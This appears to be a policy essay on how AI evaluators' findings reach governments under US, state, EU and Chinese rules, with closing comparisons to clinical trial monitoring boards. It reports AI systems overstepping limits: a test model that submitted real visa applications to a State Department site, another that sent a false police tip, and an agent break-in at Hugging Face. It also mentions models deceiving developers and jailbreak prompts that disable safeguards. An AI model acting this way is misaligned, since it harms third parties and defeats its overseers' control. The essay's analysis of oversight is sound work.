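The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia), gives outside evaluators a role. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and an independent board committee to receive reports from everyone else and make sure the company fixes what they find.

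The auditor reports to the board. The accord does not require either of them to tell the government anything, although the government persuaded the companies to sign. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

On 3 December, the administration and the companies set deadlines for the pledge. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the January deadline. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and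 set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December would give its board at most a month of the auditor's work, which is enough only for a narrow check.

An auditor could therefore find something alarming and do everything the accord expects without the White House ever hearing of it. Officials could ask about the auditor's report at one of their meetings with the companies, but they would be relying on the companies to answer.

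### The demand of 9 October 2026

Federal officials asked for reports of one kind of finding. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test model that was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. Anthropic told the department on 8 October.

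The next day, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told AI companies that they must disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The task force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At their first official meeting, on 15 October, they discussed no new laws or rules.

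The demand seems to have no legal force of its own, since none of these accounts identifies a statute, regulation, contract or other legal basis for it. A company that ignored it might still face consequences, because the officials making the demand have other powers. Andrew Ferguson, one of the four leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Another, Emil Michael, is a senior official in the department that buys AI for the armed forces. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

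By November the administration was offering companies incentives to share information. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, because the prospect of enforcement was discouraging them from reporting. Emergent is a software vendor, and its account is inconsistent about the date of the meeting. But Newsroom America lists a bulletin from CSIS, a Washington think tank, that also covers the task force's recommendations on liability for cyberattacks. If the story is right, the administration was treating these reports as voluntary by then, whatever it had called them in October.

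The demand addresses companies that develop AI and does not mention evaluators. Michael is building the system labs will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to federal officials. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* is voluntary guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with two other federal agencies, NIST, which sets technical standards, and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity. The NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists it under 16 October.

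The guidance may matter more to evaluators than the demand does. Hoefer explains that it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction, compromising the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that came close to being control incidents, and creates channels for reporting both to the three agencies. An evaluator that runs a developer's model on the evaluator's own computers is arguably the operator. On that reading, the outside lab in the Gemini case could have reported the hack itself, at least if its agreement with Google allowed it to.

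Even a binding duty to report incidents immediately on discovery would not shorten the time a company takes to discover them. In July, another Anthropic test model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. An evaluator reading the logs in August might have shortened that delay.

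### What the state laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, the first of the American laws, took effect in January 2026 and requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

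The definition is narrow. It covers four things:

- someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), with death or injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

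The last item excludes deception that occurs within an evaluation designed to elicit it. An evaluator who tests whether a model will deceive its developer can therefore find that it does without producing anything the developer must report. The legislature's choice is understandable, because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests every day and reporting each instance would give the state more reports than it could handle, but it also exempts the best early evidence of the danger.

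California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for mandatory reporting. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) read the law the same way in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. SB 53 required neither OpenAI's report on the break-in nor METR's investigation.

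Two provisions of SB 53 can help evaluators' findings reach the state. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers, so an evaluator can report an incident directly, though it is not required to. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An evaluator's finding about an unreleased model could reach the state this way before any harm occurs, if the developer includes it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator who uncovers a false safety claim therefore has evidence of a possible violation, but the law does not require the evaluator to report it.

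The public will learn little from these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records rules.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. They cut the reporting time to 72 hours while using essentially the same definition as California, according to Fischer and Presta. The shorter deadline is a big improvement for incidents that qualify. But when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer could therefore spend three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies and still report on time.

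Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside review. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Annual audits are a slow way to report dangerous capabilities, since a developer may release several models between audits. They are better suited to finding false safety claims or controls that were documented but never implemented, neither of which is an incident.

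What auditors find will depend heavily on what they can see. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors, with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. In one task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive, and data and computing power could not fully replace it. In another, the auditor had to recognise lies by four large language models, and most of the improvement came from the first level of access to the models' internal layers. For estimating whether a model treats two groups of people differently, data and computing power mattered more than access. These are laboratory simulations, and two of the three tasks used small classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to auditing a company. They do suggest that an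 auditor who sees only a model's outputs will be least able to detect what a developer wants to hide.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act also puts the duty to report on the developer. Article 55 requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. That duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations.

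A Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, clarifies "undue delay" by setting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

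OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at all. Fischer and Presta explain that the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, and the break-in arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Still, OpenAI reported the break-in and the AI Office pressed for more, so the EU got further than California did. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require independent investigations of incidents or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

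Europe and the United States differ more in how they handle findings that are not incidents. The Code expects signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer must also send the AI Office a report on each model and attach any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. An evaluator's account of a dangerous capability can therefore reach the AI Office without anyone deciding whether it is an incident. However, the developer still controls what is sent, and a strict confidentiality agreement with the evaluator could keep the evaluator's report out.

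The AI Office can also obtain findings without relying on an evaluator chosen by the developer. Under Article 92 of the Act, it may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and it may appoint independent experts to do this. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. The appointed experts work for the Office and report to it, even if the developer disagrees with the results. The Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can formally alert the Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

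Article 78 requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including these experts, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain through their work. FAR.AI, which briefs the Commission under contract, may be able to tell the Office things it can't tell the public. If it reports a flaw in one developer's model, it probably can't warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw, unless the Office agrees.

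### How much depends on the developer

| Route | Who reports | To whom | How soon | May or must an evaluator report to the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISSI and UK AISI | The institute that ran the test | The developer and parts of the institute's own government | No announced deadline | The institutes are the state; private evaluators have no role |
| White House accord | External auditor and the company's own teams | A committee of the company's board | No deadline for the auditor's report | No provision for it |
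| Demand of 9 October 2026 | Developer | Federal officials | Immediately | No duty; voluntary federal channels exist |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | May, as a member of the public |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | The state | 72 hours | No duty to report |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Developer | The state | 72 hours; annual audits from 2028 | No duty to report incidents |
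| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Must, if the AI Office appointed it |

Reporting duties fall overwhelmingly on the developer. Europe is the only place where an evaluator clearly owes a government a report on a developer's model, and only because the government engaged the evaluator.

The statutes, rather than the developer, define which incidents are reportable, and a developer that wrongly decides that an incident falls outside the definitions has broken the law. But the state sees only the incidents that the developer reports, so it has little chance of noticing a missing one. Evaluators are among the few outsiders who might notice, so their freedom to speak to officials matters more than shortening the reporting deadline by another day or two.

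That freedom is patchy. California's public channel accepts an evaluator's report, but the channel doesn't by itself release the evaluator from a confidentiality agreement, and state whistleblower protections mainly cover a company's employees. An evaluator could instead publish its findings for officials to read. METR's report on Hugging Face reached the US Senate in roughly this way, when METR's president gave written testimony. But an evaluator can publish only what remains after the developer's redactions, and the report may not appear for months. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research, the developers, the companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators, and does not list mandatory reporting among these sources.

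The claim also overstates how much depends on the developer's willingness to disclose. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it still didn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nor does a failed filter or a dangerous test result, however open the developer is. Of the four kinds of finding, only incidents have a reporting deadline under these rules, and most recent incidents did not qualify. A dangerous capability can reach the EU through the report on the model. The American state laws provide no separate route for reporting a weak safeguard, except perhaps a developer's summary of internal risks.

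### Proposals to give evaluators a legal role

GovAI wants to extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of a safe harbour (protection from penalties) for companies that report early and candidly. The requirement to investigate would make the most difference to evaluators. METR, for example, could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, but an investigator with legal authority could insist on access.

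A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require more frequent outside evaluation. It would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. As the headline indicates, Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the bill. Evaluations every four months would catch most new models near their release. Apollo's placement at OpenAI is also four months long, so a developer that wanted work of that depth each time would have evaluators on site all year. There may not be enough qualified people to do this for every large developer, and a shortage would push companies toward quicker, shallower assessments.

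Fortune compares the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, with financial auditing. Whether the comparison holds depends on who receives the independent verifier's report. A verifier that answers only to the company that hired it would be closer to a consultant than to a financial auditor, who can have a statutory duty to report a client to the regulator.

Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes furthest. He called for legislation that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block is important for reporting because, under present American law, an official who learns of a dangerous capability before release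 can do little except call the company. If the official could stop the training run, an evaluator's warning could lead to action, and the waiting period would allow time for it. The developer would also have a much stronger reason to control what the evaluator says.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The general charge is that established companies ask for rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't, then help write them. Anthropic is an established company and its chief executive wrote the outline, so the suspicion is fair. But it is a weaker argument against reporting duties, because the outline is for frontier labs and New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so neither burdens start-ups much. Capture is a more serious danger in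 the choice of evaluators. If the law requires an outside evaluation and lets each developer choose and pay its own evaluator, developers will decide which evaluators stay in business.

Hoefer raises another problem that applies to nearly all of these proposals. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Developers who expect their reports to end up in court will write less in them. Evaluators' drafts could become less candid for the same reason if the law required evaluators to pass their findings to the state, because lawyers would then want to review every draft before anyone sent it. A safe harbour would reduce the problem for companies that report promptly, and it should probably cover the evaluator's private report as well as the developer's own. It should not protect a developer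 that knew of an incident, told its evaluator to keep quiet, and reported only after the evaluator had reached the regulator another way.

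## When a government has its own interest in a finding

An official who receives an evaluator's finding may not want to act on it. Governments spy through flaws in software, promote their own industries, buy AI systems and run insecure networks, and a finding about a model can matter to any of these. The official may have a good reason to hold the finding back, but that reason may have little to do with the safety of the model's users, and the evaluator may never learn it.

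### Why an official might hold a finding back

Intelligence agencies may want to use a flaw that an evaluator finds. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about and has not patched. Models that can find zero-days interest the same agencies. By April 2026 the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened to only about 40 organisations, according to The Daily Signal, which cites Axios. Suppose an evaluator finds that a popular foreign chatbot can be tricked into revealing other people's conversations. A safety official would want the developer to fix this, while an intelligence officer in the same government might prefer to leave it unfixed.

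Governments also want their own AI companies to succeed. When the Commerce Department renamed its testing centre CAISI in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Those two jobs conflict when an American model does badly in a test. In May 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Trump had called off an executive order on AI safety over concerns that it would inhibit growth, though he signed another order, on AI security, on 2 June.

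The centre's publications have helped American companies too. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises the centre for showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. The comparisons may well be accurate, but nobody in Washington had a commercial reason to suppress them, so they are weak evidence of how officials would treat a bad result for an American company. The publication of flaws that CAISI found in OpenAI's agent is better evidence, though OpenAI had already fixed them, which made the news much less damaging.

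A finding can embarrass the government. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes flaws found through testing of Mythos. Keeping such flaws secret until someone repairs them is sensible, but it also spares the agencies that run the systems some awkward questions, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more.

Researchers may suppress their own findings, even without officials intervening. *Documenting the Trump administration assault on public health research* (Salmon, 2026) describes an analysis of 244 scholarly and news sources on political interference since January 2025. Almost 6,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health, worth nearly $15 billion, were disrupted in some way. Many grantees got their money back after a challenge, but researchers had begun to anticipate sanctions and change their behaviour. The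 analysis set out to document interference and relied on published accounts, so it can't show how common self-censorship is. Still, an AI evaluator that depends on government grants would face the same temptation to soften a report.

Finally, the government may be a customer. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers in response (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month amid a dispute with Anthropic over supply chains. By 1 July the Commerce Department was lifting the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). A report of a serious flaw in Mythos 5 during those weeks would have helped officials who wanted to keep the controls and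 annoyed those who wanted to use the model again. Either group might have judged the report by whether it helped their case.

### How the United States decides whether to disclose a flaw

The United States has a formal procedure for weighing the first of these interests, the wish to use a flaw, against the public's interest in a repair. It is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and an "equity" is a stake that an agency has in the decision. The government published the charter on 15 November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the release partly to allegations that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government was withholding. The charter sets out these steps:

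1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet publicly known, submits it to a secretariat that the NSA runs. The agency describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends disclosing or restricting the information.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake have five business days to agree with the recommendation or object.
3. If agencies disagree, they have seven business days to negotiate. Failing that, the Equities Review Board decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote.
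4. An agency that disputes the result can take the matter up to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. If it is to restrict, the board reconsiders every year until the government discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public or something else removes the danger.

The board's members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA, which takes part through the Department of Defense, runs the secretariat of a process in which it has a large stake.

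Under the charter, board members first consider defence. They ask how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether the vendor would issue a patch and customers would install it. They then consider how useful the flaw is to spies, police or the armed forces, whether another method would work as well, and how industry and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about it. The charter does not weight these criteria, so two boards could apply them honestly to the same flaw and reach opposite decisions. It also sets no final date for disclosure, unlike private researchers who give vendors a deadline.

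An evaluator's report could enter this process. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), an earlier, secret version, covered flaws that government contractors discovered and flaws that private companies or foreign allies disclosed to the government. Under the current charter, agreements with private or foreign partners can restrict what the government does with a flaw, so the wording of an evaluator's contract could matter a good deal. The process is better suited to a flaw that lets an attacker hijack an AI agent, which is much like any other software flaw, than to a finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen. In the second case there may be no patch to release, and the charter was not designed to decide whom to warn.

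The public learns very little about the outcomes. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists 39 flaws disclosed to vendors or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the yearly review evidently does release some flaws that the government had held back. The number that vendors later patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it.

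The appendix doesn't say how many flaws the government kept, so the 39 disclosures don't show how open its policy is. They would be most of the flaws if the board had considered 45, but fewer than a tenth if it had considered 400. Congress's intelligence committees are supposed to receive a classified report with the number of flaws submitted for review and the number that agencies discovered but excluded. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that loopholes in the process allow such exclusions. It adds that the law called for public appendices going back to 2018, but that only the one for 2023 had appeared.

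### The argument over keeping flaws

Critics object that a government which keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed to it. The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's release to concern about hoarded exploits after the government lost control of classified hacking tools that attackers then used widely. The best-known was EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. After someone stole and published it, the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world in May 2017, disrupting British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, so the victims could have protected themselves, but they would have had much longer to do so if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it first found it.

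Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, replied that the country had to keep some capabilities for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes the administration's further argument that "we have given up some really exquisite capabilities" to make others safer. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed over 91% of the flaws it reviewed internally, and that vendors had already fixed some of the rest. But a handful of undisclosed flaws in very common products could do more harm than hundreds of minor ones.

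Much of this dispute depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. If rivals rarely do, keeping it secret does the public little harm. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data that same year and put the yearly rate at roughly 15% to 20%. Both estimates predate AI systems that can search for flaws in bulk. If one model can find a flaw, another model of similar ability probably can too, so the case for keeping flaws secret is likely to be weaker now than when Joyce made it. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the large number of vulnerabilities that AI will find.

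The government has responded to the flood of vulnerabilities with Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the official promises about it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first. An evaluator asked to contribute should find out whether agencies that exploit vulnerabilities can see what it submits.

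### Chinese and European rules on reporting flaws

China's rule, in force since September 2021, requires companies that supply network products to report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The state may know about the flaw well before a patch exists. The ministry passes reports to the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. In 2022, Microsoft wrote that the growing use of zero-days by hackers based in China probably reflected the first full year of the rule. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, but the rule does make such use possible.

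The rule also generally bars people who find flaws from publishing details before a patch is available, or giving undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. An evaluator in China that found a flaw in an American chatbot could apparently tell the American developer, but not UK AISI. Even telling the supplier before the government can be risky. In late 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to the foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

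The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter deadline but requires reports in fewer cases. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Because the rule covers only flaws already under attack, manufacturers don't have to report a weakness that an evaluator finds in a private test. The Act applies much more clearly to software that customers install, including many AI agents, than to a chatbot used through a website.

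In 2023, dozens of security experts warned that a draft of the Act would give many government bodies access to a continually updated collection of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies might misuse and hackers might steal. The final text lets the response team that first receives a report delay passing it on for cybersecurity reasons, which reduces the risk of a leak. But it doesn't set up anything like the American board to stop a member state's spies from exploiting a flaw. The EU's rule is safer than China's mainly because it collects fewer flaws, and because someone is already exploiting those it collects.

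### CAISSI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the administration put Trump's latest executive order into effect, and also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

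The centre had still not resumed publication when the Associated Press reported on it on 8 November, five months after the order and three months after the administration finished its new testing framework. A pause of a few weeks to settle new procedures would have been easy to defend, but by then the delay looked more like a policy of not publishing.

Some of the objections came from Trump's own party. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote on 30 June to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to his office (2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish where possible because its research helped American developers compete. A government that wants to help an industry can therefore have a reason to publish findings as well as to withhold them.

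The centre was also losing its leaders. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

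Meanwhile, control was moving towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

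Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though nobody has publicly documented a case. The unwritten arrangement is still worrying because it doesn't specify who can change a draft, who must see it or who has to record a disagreement. An evaluator that shares results with the centre can't be sure whether it is informing technical staff, presidential advisers or both.

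There is a reasonable case for the move. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Others told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money. A small office with no permanent director is easy to ignore, and a warning is more useful if it reaches someone who can call a company's chief executive. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

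An evaluator can be close to a national leader and still publish its findings. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the British Prime Minister, and the institute still publishes results that developers dislike, though it mostly tests American models, so Britain has less of its own industry to protect. The Associated Press offers an American comparison, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The White House could have taken charge of CAISSI, raised its budget and kept its reports public.

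### The secret testing framework

The administration finished its unpublished framework for reviewing powerful models on 1 August. It previewed the text for selected technology companies but generally left out smaller companies and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. The framework is voluntary, but a company that knows what reviewers look for can prepare months earlier than a rival that doesn't.

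Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued several federal agencies over the matter, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later the text was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government then handed over 132 pages of records with nearly all the substance blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and the US Chief Technology Officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

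The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the National Cyber Director's office wrote to Protect Democracy, declining to produce key documents despite the agreement.

Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. Her argument holds even if no one has acted corruptly. The government can fairly hide some test questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. The same reason would not justify hiding which officials receive the results, how long they have to act or whether an evaluator may also tell the developer. Evaluators need to know these terms before they agree to help with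 a review.

### How classification can silence a private evaluator

Classification can restrict an evaluator more than an unpublished framework does, because it can stop the evaluator from repeating something it already knows. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, the US government can classify information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. This usually excludes an evaluator's work for a private developer if the work uses no government information, but it can include the same kind of work done under a federal contract. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons an important exception, because it can restrict design information no matter who produces it. An evaluator testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons should therefore get legal advice before it starts.

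An evaluator's staff need security clearances to see classified material, and must sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose it. They may share it only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know. Staff who break the agreement can lose their clearances, and the evaluator can lose its contract as a result. In serious cases, they can be prosecuted. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors as well as civil servants.

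Suppose an evaluator working for a federal agency finds a short prompt that disables a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and the agency classifies the prompt. The evaluator can't describe it to the developer's engineers unless they have clearances, and most people who build filters probably don't. If the prompt also works on another company's model, that company stays unprotected until the agency decides to warn it.

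Warning a foreign government would be harder still. The earlier equities policy was marked NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals. An evaluator could not share a finding with that marking with UK AISI, even if the institute were testing the same model at the time. The agency could arrange to share it with an ally, but the evaluator could not. The evaluator might not even be allowed to tell the public that it had found anything.

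The evaluator's other clients would suffer too. If it also had staff embedded at the developer, those who knew about the prompt might see their colleagues prepare to release a model with the flaw. They could not explain the danger and might have to withdraw from the work without giving a reason. Even an evaluator that later found the same prompt in unclassified work would have to worry that publishing it would confirm a secret.

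Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Someone with authorised access can challenge a classification, and can take evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or, through the proper procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees. These protections are slow, and everyone who receives the challenge or evidence is part of the same government. They also help less when officials have mixed motives, because a genuine security reason can justify a classification that also spares someone embarrassment.

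Agencies can avoid much of the problem by warning developers about a flaw without disclosing the secret details. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, which the company announced in 2025. The agency wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who used the list to build the filter. Similarly, an agency could tell the developer which kind of biological request gets through without revealing the prompt itself or how anyone found it. But this takes time and works only if the agency wants the flaw fixed.

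An evaluator can protect itself to some extent by running its tests for developers on separate computers, with staff who haven't seen classified material, and by keeping dated records of what those staff find. If they find the prompt independently, the evaluator has a good argument that the government does not control the finding and that the evaluator may tell the developer. Small evaluators will struggle to maintain two separate teams, particularly when only a few of their staff can test for biological weapons.

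## How clinical trial monitoring boards handle confidential results

Medical researchers have decades of practice at keeping the people who know a confidential result apart from the people it could influence. Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee, sometimes called a data and safety monitoring board, that sees the confidential interim results and advises whether the trial should continue. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, usually doesn't see those results until the trial ends. The committee therefore has to decide what to tell the sponsor and when, much as an AI evaluator does with a developer.

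### Why the sponsor stays blind

In a typical drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who received which. Someone has to compare the two groups while the trial is running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, gives the example of a diabetes drug in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). People with diabetes already have a higher risk of heart attacks, so a doctor can't tell from one patient's heart attack whether the drug caused it. The danger can be detected only by counting the heart attacks in each group.

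But knowing the interim results can spoil the trial. A doctor who hears that the drug is ahead may start recruiting different patients. A sponsor that knows the results may want to change the trial's endpoint, the outcome it measures, or stop enrolling some kinds of patient. Even if the sponsor has a good reason from outside the trial, nobody can tell afterwards how much the results influenced the change. According to the guidance, an employee could reveal the results through a facial expression. Staying blind to the results also protects a commercial sponsor from trouble under securities law.

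Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed formal monitoring committees in 1967 because people who run a trial may not judge its interim data objectively. FDA rules require a committee only for emergency research without patients' consent, though the agency recommends one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness.

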